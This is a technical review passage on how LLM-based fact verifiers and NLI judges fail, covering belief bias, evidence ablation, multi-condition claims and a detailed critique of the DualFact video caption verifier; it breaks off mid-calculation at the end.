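Clues in a claim's wording affect models trained on labelled pairs that contain those clues. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models memorize facts during general pretraining. These memorized facts can therefore also affect a prompted judge that was never trained on an NLI dataset.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) first asked three models whether each claim was true, false or unknown, without showing them any evidence. They then paired the claims with evidence that mentioned the same names but had a randomly chosen verb phrase. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the claim that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9,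 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly say the evidence supported a claim if they had already called the claim true.

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on original pairs whose label agreed with its belief and 10.8 on pairs whose label went against it. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the opposite error in newer models, which rejected answers they should have accepted. Each judge model graded an answer to a question against a reference answer, and was supposed to follow the reference even when the researchers had replaced it with a wrong one. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference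 they were given. The drop nearly vanished when the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, so it was caused by references that conflicted with the answer the judge would have given, not by the swap itself.

Reasoning made the drop much smaller. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the same questions without its thinking mode and 13.8 with it, while GPT-5 lost only 2.3. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Some of the random swaps are absurd, though, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. With more plausible wrong references, Qwen-3-30B lost 19.1 points without thinking.

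Instructions can improve accuracy on a simpler task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) describes ten models that had to confirm that a user held a belief they had stated. The models did worse when the belief was false, because they checked whether it was true instead. Telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy.

Deleting the evidence that a verifier cites is a more direct test. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a verdict and the sentences supporting it, deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a verifier should switch to "not enough info" once the supporting sentence is deleted. Llama 3 8B sometimes kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead. The table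 gives results on FEVER claims that the full evidence supports or refutes.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all evidence | Share of accuracy left after one deletion | After four deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
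| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

An ideal verifier would score near zero in the last column. The middle column is harder to interpret, because another sentence in the document may also support the claim. The 89% for ordinary training probably exaggerates the role of memory. Deng and colleagues left out FEVER's not-enough-info claims, so that model was never trained on the label it was supposed to switch to. Still, the result shows that a verifier can be 96% accurate and yet rarely change its verdict when its evidence is removed. Training on examples with deleted evidence, which MiniCheck's synthetic data also includes, fixed this but lowered accuracy on a set of climate claims from 84.5% to 74.9%.

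### Claims that bundle several conditions

A verifier can also read the evidence correctly but stop before checking the whole claim. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breast cancer trial that requires a HER2-positive invasive tumour larger than 2 cm and admits only Japanese women. The claim is that women with such tumours can enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background. A verifier that stops after confirming the disease and the tumour size will accept this claim.

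Liu and colleagues call a condition salient if the evidence addresses it directly, in one place. A full check accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every condition, while the shortcut checks only the most salient one. The two differ only when the most salient condition holds and another fails, in which case the shortcut wrongly accepts the claim. Test sets rarely contain such claims, because their builders usually create false claims by changing one prominent detail, such as a number or a name.

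The missing cases were built from true claims about clinical trials, tables and charts in three existing benchmarks. GPT-5-mini listed five facts stated in the evidence, three relationships between those facts, and three conclusions drawn from the relationships. It then altered one relationship or conclusion, left the facts unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the error. One author checked the results and kept 583 of the 685 claims.

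The table shows how often eight models accepted ordinary false claims and the new ones. The last column gives the average over the three kinds of evidence.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts | True claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 11% | 7% → 9% | 8% → 12% | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% → 15% | 8% → 18% | 16% → 27% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 9% → 23% | 12% → 23% | 12% → 37% | 17% |
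| GPT-4o-mini | 15% → 27% | 19% → 33% | 41% → 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13% → 26% | 11% → 26% | 13% → 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% → 18% | 9% → 17% | 9% → 24% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 14% | 8% → 11% | 5% → 17% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% → 15% | 10% → 13% | 9% → 14% | 35% |

False acceptance rose in every case, although with about 200 claims per cell, a rise of two or three points could be chance. The models with the smallest rises also rejected about 30% of true claims or more, so their smaller rises partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers rewrote ordinary false claims to be longer and more formal, so longer wording doesn't explain the rises.

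Reasoning models still accepted more of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. The reasoning model o4-mini had some of the largest increases. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, in thinking mode, accepted 6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 27% of the new ones.

Prompting only made the verifier stricter or more lenient. Liu and colleagues tried four prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one, they told it to reject only claims the evidence contradicts; in another, to accept only claims with explicit support for every part. The other two added an instruction to split the claim into parts first. The stricter prompts caught more of the new false claims but rejected more true ones, and even the strictest caught the new claims less reliably than ordinary false claims. Training Qwen3-8B on such claims likewise made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning.

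*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most models favoured one answer, either yes or no, a bias that their overall accuracy did not reveal. The bias tended to shrink with model size in three families but grew in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

To find where the check failed, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of GPT-5-mini's analysis. The list of facts didn't help consistently, but adding the relationships did, which suggests that the models had trouble combining facts. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the breast cancer example one line of the evidence rules out the claim. The relationships also sometimes state the error in the false claim.

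### Why the benchmark score can stay high

A shortcut doesn't lower a verifier's accuracy on a test set where it happens to give the right labels. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed claims use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other claims. If the three labels are equally common, a verifier that accepts every claim using only premise words will judge about 96% of those claims correctly.

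Removing a shortcut may therefore not improve a model's score on a standard benchmark such as MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding and removing shortcuts in text classifiers. The method raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on HANS claims that reuse the text's words but aren't supported by it, though results varied widely between runs. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.6% to 83.7%.

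Generated claims are harder to verify. A summarizer takes much of its wording from the document, even when it attaches an action to the wrong person or drops a condition, so its false claims share nearly as many words with the evidence as its true ones. The most prominent part of a false claim is also often right.

On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 24.4% of true claims and accepted 12.7% of ordinary false ones. With these error rates, the formula from the first section implies that a real difference of 10 points between two systems would appear as about 6 points. The model accepted 39.4% of the new false claims, so if the systems' false claims were like those, the same difference would appear as less than 4 points.

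### When the label itself is in doubt

Some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements with the label. For *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, two people judged 315 of the Hebrew pairs and matched the labels on 83% and 89%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched 80%, so most of its 20% error rate would be expected of a human reader too. McKenna and colleagues inspected their randomly paired evidence and found that it supported the claim in 9.6% of cases, so some of the acceptances they counted as false were correct. This would explain the doubled rate only if such pairs were concentrated among claims the models believed.

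BERT accepted nearly every claim in HANS, and doubtful labels can't explain this. Three linguists got 97% right. Crowd workers got only 76% right overall, but they did about equally well on supported claims (75%) and unsupported ones (77%).

The objection is stronger against the smaller gaps in *When Verification Fails*. Most of the 102 claims that the author discarded were ambiguous, and the author could see the planted error while judging, which makes it easier to miss another reading. A few remaining ambiguous claims could explain GPT-5.4's rises of two to five points. Ambiguity could explain Gemini 3.0 Flash's 27-point rise on charts only if more than a quarter of the retained claims were acceptable.

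## DualFact: a trained video verifier beside an untrained text verifier

Studies of text and video verifiers usually check different claims, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy a verifier loses when its evidence is video. In *DualFact+*, Oguz, Hamidullah and colleagues (2026) gave the same claims to two verifiers, one using a video clip as evidence and the other using a human-written caption of that clip. Their system, DualFact, checks machine-written captions of how-to videos. A language model breaks each caption into short facts, and a verifier labels each fact supported or refuted. The final score, which the paper also calls MultiFactScore, is the share of facts labeled supported.

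The videos come from YouCook3 and CraftBench. YouCook3 reworks the captions of the cooking dataset YouCook2, while CraftBench is a new dataset that shows people making furniture and other useful objects.

| | Cooking, training | Cooking, test | Crafting, training | Crafting, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Videos | 300 | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Clips | 2,570 | 1,800 | 1,735 | 1,468 |
| Conceptual facts | 7,725 | 4,668 | 4,468 | 4,197 |
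| Contextual facts | 6,826 | 3,242 | 3,429 | 3,108 |

### From "Stir it" to seven facts

Annotators first split the captions so that each describes a single action, and marked where that action starts and ends in the video. For example, they split "Cut the tomatoes and potatoes and transfer to the pan" into one clip of cutting and another of transferring.

Many of the resulting captions are very short. "Stir it" doesn't name the food, tool or container, so there is almost nothing to check. Instructions often omit such details because the viewer can see or remember them. In *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions*, Batra, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2025) give the example of "add cucumber to the bowl" followed by "add sliced tomatoes", where the second step leaves out the bowl. They found that multimodal models, including GPT-4o, struggled to fill in such gaps.

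In DualFact, human annotators do this step by watching the clip and adding details to the caption. For example, "Stir it" becomes "Stir the soup with a spoon in the pot." An annotator may add an object, tool or location only if it is visible in at least one frame, and may not infer it from how people usually cook. If several bowls are in view and it is unclear which one the cook is using, the annotator leaves the location blank. Annotators added about 1.5 details per cooking clip and 1.25 per crafting clip. Their agreement on this step was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87), though lower than on dividing captions or writing facts (0.92 to 0.97).

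The annotators then turned the full caption into two sets of facts.

| Kind | Facts |
| --- | --- |
| Contextual | stir soup; stir with spoon; stir in pot |
| Conceptual | Action = stirring; Ingredient = soup; Tool = spoon; Location = pot |

A contextual fact connects the action to one thing involved in it, so such facts can distinguish pouring water into flour from pouring flour into water. A conceptual fact names only what fills a role in the step, and it is meant to stay the same whether a caption uses "cut" or "slice".

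Neither set covers quantities, colours, sizes or the order of events. In the first section's onion caption, which had five atomic claims, DualFact would check that the man chops onions and tips them into a pan, but not the colour of his jacket, the number of onions or whether the pan is hot.

### How the two verifiers work

| | Video verifier (DualFact-V) | Text verifier (DualFact-T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
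| Evidence | The clip | A person's caption of the clip |
| Model | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | A pretrained language model that the paper doesn't name |
| Training for the task | True facts and generated false ones | None |
| Possible verdicts | Supported, refuted | Supported, refuted |

The paper calls the text verifier's evidence the "gold caption" but does not specify whether this is the original caption or the expanded one. It is almost certainly the expanded one, because the text verifier got 98.77% of tool facts right in the cooking videos, and original wording such as "Stir it" could not support a fact like Tool = spoon.

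Oguz and colleagues trained the video verifier on clips, each paired with its true facts, labelled "supported", and with false facts written by a language model, labelled "refuted". Adjusting all seven billion weights of Qwen2.5-VL would take a lot of memory, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. So they used low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021).

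Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the input of each layer. Low-rank adaptation freezes such a matrix, *W*₀, and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, alongside it. For an input *x*, the layer's output is then

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

If *W*₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* and *k*. If *d* and *k* are 4,000 and *r* is 16, *W*₀ holds 16 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 128,000, less than 1% as many. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, adding *BA* to *W*₀ lets the model run as fast as the original.

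*BA* can change the layer in only *r* independent directions. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task rarely needs more. In their tests on four language models, the method did about as well as adjusting every weight, or better. On GPT-3, it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The guess seems reasonable for a verifier too, since Qwen2.5-VL can already recognize spoons and pots and mainly has to learn to turn what it recognizes into a verdict.

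Oguz and colleagues added these adapters to the model's attention and feed-forward layers and to its output layer. They stored the frozen weights at four bits each, which takes about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14 at sixteen bits. They don't report the adapters' rank.

### Did the video verifier need training?

According to the paper, checking facts against text requires no training. This is plausible here because the expanded caption already contains the word "spoon", and pretraining prepares a language model to compare sentences. The video verifier's task is harder because it must find the spoon in the frames, determine that the cook is stirring with it, and match this to a phrase like "Tool is spoon".

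However, the paper reports no score for Qwen2.5-VL without the adapters, so it doesn't show that the video verifier needed training or how much training helped. It also doesn't test a trained text verifier such as MiniCheck. The two routes differ in evidence, model and training, so one can't attribute the gap between their scores to the evidence alone. If anything, training should have narrowed the gap, because only the video verifier was trained.

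Another project included the missing baseline. In *Advancing Reference-free Evaluation of Video Captions with Factual Analysis*, Roy Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025) trained models from the same Qwen2.5-VL family, also with low-rank adapters, to rate video captions from 1 to 5. A language model had inserted wrong objects and actions into the training captions. The researchers compared the models' ratings with people's using Kendall's tau, which on their scale is 100 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

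| Model | Training | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | None | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Ratings only | 34.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Ratings and a list of the wrong words | 37.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 34.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ratings and a list of the wrong words | 42.58 |

The untrained models had about four fifths of the trained models' agreement with people. More than half of the smaller model's gain from training came from also learning to identify which words were wrong. DualFact's verifier learns only from the labels "supported" and "refuted", but its facts are so short that learning to identify the wrong word would probably help less.

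Training made a much bigger difference to an older model. *VideoCon* (Bansal, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model scores a true caption above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. Training raised this from 57.2% to 84.6% on false captions written by a language model, and from 66.8% to 78.3% on ones written by people. The gain depended on the false captions used in training. When these were taken at random from the rest of the dataset, the model reached only 59.7% on the language model's captions.

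Without training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL would probably do better than guessing on DualFact's facts too. But we can't tell from results on ratings of whole captions how many points of the trained verifier's accuracy come from the adapters.

### Accuracy on annotated facts

To test the verifiers themselves, Oguz and colleagues ran both on the annotators' true facts and the generated false ones. These are the average accuracies:

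| Facts | Video verifier | Text verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouCook3, conceptual | 88.07% | 98.92% |
| YouCook3, contextual | 79.89% | 93.83% |
| CraftBench, conceptual | 79.93% | 94.82% |
| CraftBench, contextual | 78.29% | 97.95% |

The video verifier is 11 to 20 points less accurate than the text verifier. Both judged the same facts, so badly worded facts can't explain most of the difference. A breakdown by role and preposition shows where the video verifier did worst.

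| Fact | YouCook3, video | YouCook3, text | CraftBench, video | CraftBench, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 92.5% | 98.8% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| Location | 90.5% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 98.8% |
| Tool | 86.3% | 98.8% | 77.7% | 95.1% |
| Action + "on" | 80.4% | 92.6% | 70.7% | 96.5% |
| Action + "with" | 77.8% | 93.4% | 81.6% | 97.7% |

In both domains, the video verifier recognized the action better than the tool, probably because a hand often covers part of the tool but leaves the motion visible. Judging from the average, ingredients in the cooking videos were harder still, at around 83%, probably because they are difficult to identify once chopped or mixed.

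The paper singles out "on" and "with" as difficult in the cooking videos, but the scores don't show a consistent pattern. "On" scored slightly above the contextual average in cooking and far below it in crafting, while "with" scored below average in cooking and above it in crafting. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the objects and surfaces in the videos than on the preposition.

The text verifier made few errors, and its lowest score for any role was a little over 90%, on objects in CraftBench. These errors can't come from failing to see something. Some may involve false facts that happen to fit the caption, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

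Small error rates add up over a whole caption. "Stir it" produces four conceptual and three contextual facts. If errors were independent, the video verifier would judge all seven correctly about 31% of the time at its YouCook3 accuracies, compared with 79% for the text verifier. The errors are probably related, since a blurred clip makes several facts hard to judge at once, so both figures are likely somewhat higher.

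The paper reports only accuracy on these facts, without separating false acceptances from false rejections. Each conceptual fact has one false counterpart, so guessing would get half of them right and accuracy is close to balanced accuracy. If two captioning systems really differed by 10 points, the video verifier would measure a difference of 7.6 points on conceptual cooking facts and 6 on conceptual crafting facts, by the formula in the first section. This holds only if the systems' false claims are as easy to detect as the false counterparts.

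### False facts that are easy to spot

The constructed false facts are probably easier to detect than real captioning errors. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, wrote them from the list of true facts, without access to the video. Its instructions for conceptual facts prohibited

- any word, or part of a word, from the true facts
- synonyms, broader terms and closely related substitutes
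- changes that affect only a number or the form of a word.

A false tool had to serve a clearly different function and be inappropriate for the action. Oguz and colleagues also rejected output that repeated words from the true facts, changed only a number or surface detail, or was physically implausible. Nobody edited the remaining facts by hand.

These rules make word overlap a very reliable clue for the text verifier. Suppose the false facts for "Stir the soup with a spoon in the pot" are Action = chopping, Ingredient = potato, Tool = grater and Location = tray. A rule that accepts a fact if its word appears in the caption, treating "stirring" as "stir", would correctly classify all four true facts and all four false ones. The false claims in HANS, discussed in the previous section, are the opposite because they use only words from the evidence.

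The score of 98.92% on conceptual facts therefore doesn't show that the text verifier can distinguish roles. A simple word-matching program might score as high, and the paper doesn't report a score for one. The text verifier probably does more than match words, though, because it scored 93.83% on contextual cooking facts, where a rule requiring every word of the fact to appear in the caption would probably have scored higher.

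The video verifier can't rely on word overlap, since its evidence contains no caption, but it may use other shortcuts. A verifier that recognizes stirring could reject "Tool is grater" without locating the spoon, because people don't stir with graters. It would then probably accept "Tool is spoon" for a clip of a cook stirring with a whisk. The verifier may also have learned which words the language model tends to use in false facts, since the same prompts produced the training and test examples. The paper doesn't report a claim-only test, which would show how much the verifier relies on these word patterns.

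The rules also exclude many mistakes that a captioning model is likely to make. Oguz and colleagues' own examples of typical errors include writing "ladle" when the cook stirs with a spoon, and "add milk to egg" when the cook adds egg to milk. The rules exclude the first because a ladle is too similar to a spoon, and the second because it reuses the words of the true facts. So the gold-fact test leaves out the swapped roles that contextual facts are designed to catch. Roy Dipta and colleagues instead asked for replacements from the same category as the original object, which produces mistakes closer to the truth.

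The prompt for contextual facts contains contradictory instructions. It calls for five kinds of false fact, shown here for "stir soup", "stir with spoon" and "stir in pot".

| Kind requested | Example | Repeats a word from the true facts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong action, right object | chop soup | Yes |
| Right action, wrong object | stir potato | Yes |
| Right action, wrong tool | stir with grater | Yes |
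| Right action, wrong location | stir in tray | Yes |
| Wrong action, wrong object | chop potato | No |

The same prompt prohibits repeating any word from the true facts, so only the last kind follows all the rules. The prompt's sample answer includes "add tomato, add with spoon, add on tray", which apparently keeps the true action each time, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

The rule the language model followed affects how hard the test is. A verifier has to check the tool to reject "stir with grater", but it can reject "chop potato" by checking either word. If the filter for repeated words was strict, the contextual test would contain mostly the easier kind. The paper doesn't report how many false facts of each kind remained. It also doesn't report how many false facts there were for each true one, so it is unclear what accuracy guessing would achieve on contextual facts.

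Some of the facts generated as false may be true. The language model was given only the list of true facts, so it might propose "Location is stove" for a pot that is on a stove. When Bansal and colleagues had people check 500 of their generated false captions, 91% were valid, even though an NLI model had already removed some of the bad ones. DualFact's ban on close substitutes probably prevents some such errors, but the paper reports no comparable check.

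### What the missing neutral label costs

If the pot hides the end of the utensil, a clip may show that the cook is stirring but not whether the utensil is a spoon or a whisk. The correct label for the claim "stir with spoon" would then be neutral, which neither verifier can output.

The gold-fact test contains few such cases by design. Annotators recorded a fact only if it was clearly visible, and for CraftBench they discarded clips in which the action was ambiguous or partly hidden. The accuracies above were therefore measured on clear cases. Like Deng and colleagues' FEVER model in the previous section, the video verifier had no training examples teaching it to withhold judgement.

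When the evidence is text, neutral cases arise whenever a generated caption is more detailed than the human-written one. If a model writes "stir the soup on the stove" and the person didn't mention a stove, the person's caption neither supports nor contradicts that detail. A strict text verifier must label the detail refuted, which lowers the support rate even if the stove is visible in the video. The video verifier can check the video for the stove, which is one reason the two verifiers' support rates differ so much on generated captions, as the next section describes.

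Oguz and colleagues partly make up for the missing label with another vision-language model, which checks whether the object in a refuted fact is visible in the clip. This check can distinguish an invented stove from a real one that the person left out. It applies only to refuted facts, so it can't correct a false fact that the verifier accepted.

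## DualFact's verifiers on real captions, compared with human judges

After the tests on gold facts, Oguz and colleagues ran both verifiers on captions generated by Qwen2.5-VL, which is also the base model of the video verifier. In a user study, people judged facts from generated captions against the clip and against the human-written ("gold") caption. The table gives the share of facts each judge accepted.

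| Judge and evidence | Conceptual facts | Contextual facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video verifier, YouCook3 | 93.41% | 95.78% |
| Video verifier, CraftBench | 83.33% | 91.12% |
| People, clip | 84.30% | 60.34% |
| Text verifier, YouCook3 | 39.47% | 21.23% |
| Text verifier, CraftBench | 19.92% | 20.76% |
| People, gold caption | 45.66% | 21.55% |

The paper calls the verifiers' figures on generated facts accuracy, but they are support rates, meaning the share of facts a verifier accepts. Accuracy could not be measured because nobody had labelled all these facts true or false. A verifier that accepted everything would get 100% on them, but 50% on a set of gold facts in which half are false. The paper describes the video verifier's rise from 79.89% on gold contextual facts to 95.78% on generated ones as a gain in accuracy, but the two numbers measure different things. The comparison with human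 judges is more informative.

The paper doesn't report which dataset the user study used, how many facts it covered or how the researchers picked the clips. The facts probably came from the cooking videos, because the study's roles include "ingredient", where CraftBench has "object". The smallest numbers of facts that fit the published percentages are 172 or 173 conceptual and 116 contextual. If those are the actual counts, the 60.34% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and somewhat more if facts from the same caption tend to be right or wrong together.

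Errors in splitting the captions into facts can't explain much of the gap between the verifier and human judges. When Oguz and colleagues replaced the extracted facts with gold ones, the final score changed by less than 0.8 points on average for conceptual facts and 1.2 for contextual ones.

### More support than the error rates allow

The error formula from the first section gives the highest support rate that one could expect from the video verifier. Assume that the gold test had equally many true and false contextual facts, and that the verifier never rejected a true one. All of its errors were then false acceptances, so it accepted 2 × (1 − 0.7989) = 40.2% of the false facts. If 60.34% of the generated facts are true, as people judged, the support rate should be

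0.603 + 0.402 × 0.397 = 0.763

or about 76%. Any false rejections would lower this figure. People also put 18.10% of contextual facts in a third category, for things that are visible in the clip but irrelevant to the step. Counting those as supported raises the ceiling to 87%, which is still well below 95.78%.

To reach 95.78%, the verifier must have accepted at least 89% of the facts that people didn't mark correct, or at least 80% of those they called hallucinations. It accepted at most 40% of the constructed false facts.

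Neither assumption behind the ceiling seems wrong by enough to explain the gap between it and 95.78%. The paper doesn't report the ratio of true to false contextual facts, but 95.78% would be possible only if the gold test had at least about three true facts for every false one. The prompt asked for up to five kinds of false fact, so false facts are unlikely to have been that scarce. The sample is small, but even taking the top of the margin of error and counting visible items as supported gives a ceiling of about 92%.

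The case is weaker for conceptual facts. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 88%, or 94% if visible items are counted, and the reported 93.41% is just below the second figure. A rate that high would require nearly all the verifier's errors on gold facts to be false acceptances. If the errors were split evenly between false acceptances and false rejections, the expected support rate would be about 82%.

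### Why the verifier accepts so much

Oguz and colleagues attribute the high rates to a "model–model consistency bias", meaning that the verifier agrees with the captioner because the two are alike. This is plausible because if Qwen2.5-VL mistakes a whisk for a spoon when writing a caption, a verifier built on the same model may well repeat the mistake when checking it. Models also tend to give higher scores to text to which they assign high probability.

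Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) also found such a bias in image captioning, in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. They had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photos and then rate all 54,000 captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was overall and how well each captioner did with the judges as a group, they found that every model rated its own captions higher than the average judge did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption that mistook pieces of wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges gave that caption less than their usual score.

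When judging without reference captions, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, the same size as DualFact's verifier, rated its own captions 1.12 standard deviations higher than the average judge did. That put it near the middle of the 12 models, which ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. So the bias that Oguz and colleagues suspect probably exists, but we can't work out from standard deviations how many extra facts a verifier would accept.

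Unrelated models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. A shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to this rate, and a shared developer about 7. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they were unrelated. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially related ones, because any wrong answer they shared with the grader counted as correct.

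Models also share errors on NLI itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 MNLI pairs, each also labelled by 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that chose the better of two responses. Judges from the same family had more strongly correlated errors than judges from different families on one dataset, and slightly less correlated errors on another. Replacing DualFact's verifier with one from another family might therefore remove only part of the problem.

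The verifier may also be lenient and so accept too many facts from any captioner, whether or not the two are related. According to *VaPR* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions about images even when the right answer was "no". *OACap* (2026) reports that video-caption scorers adapted from Qwen models couldn't reliably tell correct added details from hallucinated ones.

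General leniency can't fully explain this either, because the verifier rejected most of the constructed false facts. But those facts were unusually easy to reject, and a captioner's real mistakes are mostly closer to the truth. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-checked image captions, addresses a related problem by using captions from many models, since each model has its own style and typical errors.

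The verifier supported only 68.80% of the tool facts from CraftBench, compared with 91.35% of locations, which is evidence against the idea that it accepts whatever a related model writes. I suspect that easy negatives and shared mistakes both matter, but the published results can't separate their effects.

A cleaner test would compare related and unrelated judges on the same output. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, does this for text. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, and subtracts the same excess for six control judges. The result was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model. For DualFact, the verifier could check captions from an unrelated model while people label the same facts. If it accepted nearly 90% of the false ones there too, its relation to the captioner would not be the main cause of those errors.

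### What the gold caption leaves out

The text verifier instead rejects too many correct facts, mostly because the gold captions it checks against omit them. On YouCook3, it supported 39.47% of conceptual facts and 21.23% of contextual facts, close to the 45.66% and 21.55% supported by people who had the same captions. People who had the clip accepted 84.30% and 60.34%. So at least 46% of the conceptual facts that people found correct in the clip, and at least 64% of the contextual ones, had no support in the gold caption. Rejecting these facts is an error if the goal is to check whether a caption is true of the video, but a more accurate text verifier would still reject them.

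Most of the apparent hallucinations disappear for the same reason when people can watch the clip. With only the gold caption, people had to call every unsupported fact a hallucination, which covered 54.34% of conceptual facts and 78.45% of contextual ones. With the clip, they called 8.14% and 21.55% hallucinations.

Oguz and colleagues also take the text verifier's low scores as a sign that the captions omit much of what matters in a step. A support rate can't show this, because it covers only the facts that a caption contains. If the gold caption is "Stir the soup with a spoon in the pot" and the model writes "Stir the soup", all the model's facts are supported, although the spoon and the pot are missing. A caption with all the gold facts and an equal number of true extra facts would score only 50%.

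Other video benchmarks penalize correct details in the same way. The captioning model in *Describe Anything* (2025) lost points for correctly describing a person's gestures and expression, because the reference caption didn't mention them and the judge never received the video. In the *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) benchmark, GPT-3.5 counts any event missing from a reference list as a hallucination.

The judge prompt in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) avoids this by penalizing an extra detail only if it and the reference can't both be true. This in effect restores the neutral label. But the prompt also leaves invented details unpenalized unless the reference contradicts them.

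### Omissions, hallucinations and salience errors

DualFact's remedy sorts errors into three kinds. An omission is a gold fact that the generated caption lacks. A hallucination is a fact in the caption with no basis in the video. A salience error is a mention of something that is visible but not part of the step, such as a knife lying next to the pot while the cook stirs. DualFact separates hallucinations from salience errors with its visibility check on refuted facts.

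The table shows the effect on facts that the text verifier refuted. The percentages are shares of all errors of that type, not of all facts. The remaining errors are omissions.

| Errors about | Hallucinations, gold caption only | Hallucinations after the visibility check | Salience errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingredients, YouCook3 | 34.57% | 16.89% | 17.68% |
| Tools, YouCook3 | 50.20% | 37.85% | 8.31% |
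| Locations, YouCook3 | 59.97% | 54.17% | 1.11% |
| Objects, CraftBench | 48.94% | 12.77% | 36.17% |
| Tools, CraftBench | 39.98% | 37.04% | 2.94% |
| Locations, CraftBench | 83.21% | 58.02% | 25.06% |

Checking refuted facts for visibility roughly halves the hallucination share for ingredients and cuts it by about three quarters for crafting objects, but changes it little for tools. The omission share for cooking tools rises from 49.80% to 53.83%, which is odd because this check shouldn't affect omissions.

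Visibility is also a poor test of irrelevance. A stove under the pot may be a correct detail that the gold caption left out, yet the check labels it a salience error. If a cook stirs with a whisk while a spoon lies on the counter, "stir with spoon" is false, but the check would find the spoon and label this a salience error too.

The larger problem is that the visibility model misses many objects. In a separate test, it found only 59.95% of 7,221 objects that should have been visible, and correctly labeled 82.81% of 7,878 mismatched ones as absent. It was a "pt" checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, an open vision-language model from Google. The *PaliGemma 2 model card* describes these checkpoints as intended for further fine-tuning, while the "mix" versions are ready to use. If Oguz and colleagues used the checkpoint as released, that probably explains many of the misses.

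Some of the remaining hallucinations must therefore be visible objects that the model failed to find. The size of the effect can be estimated with the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which solves the error formula for the true share. The model found 17.68 of the 34.57 points of refuted ingredients, or 51%. If *v* is the share that was really visible, then

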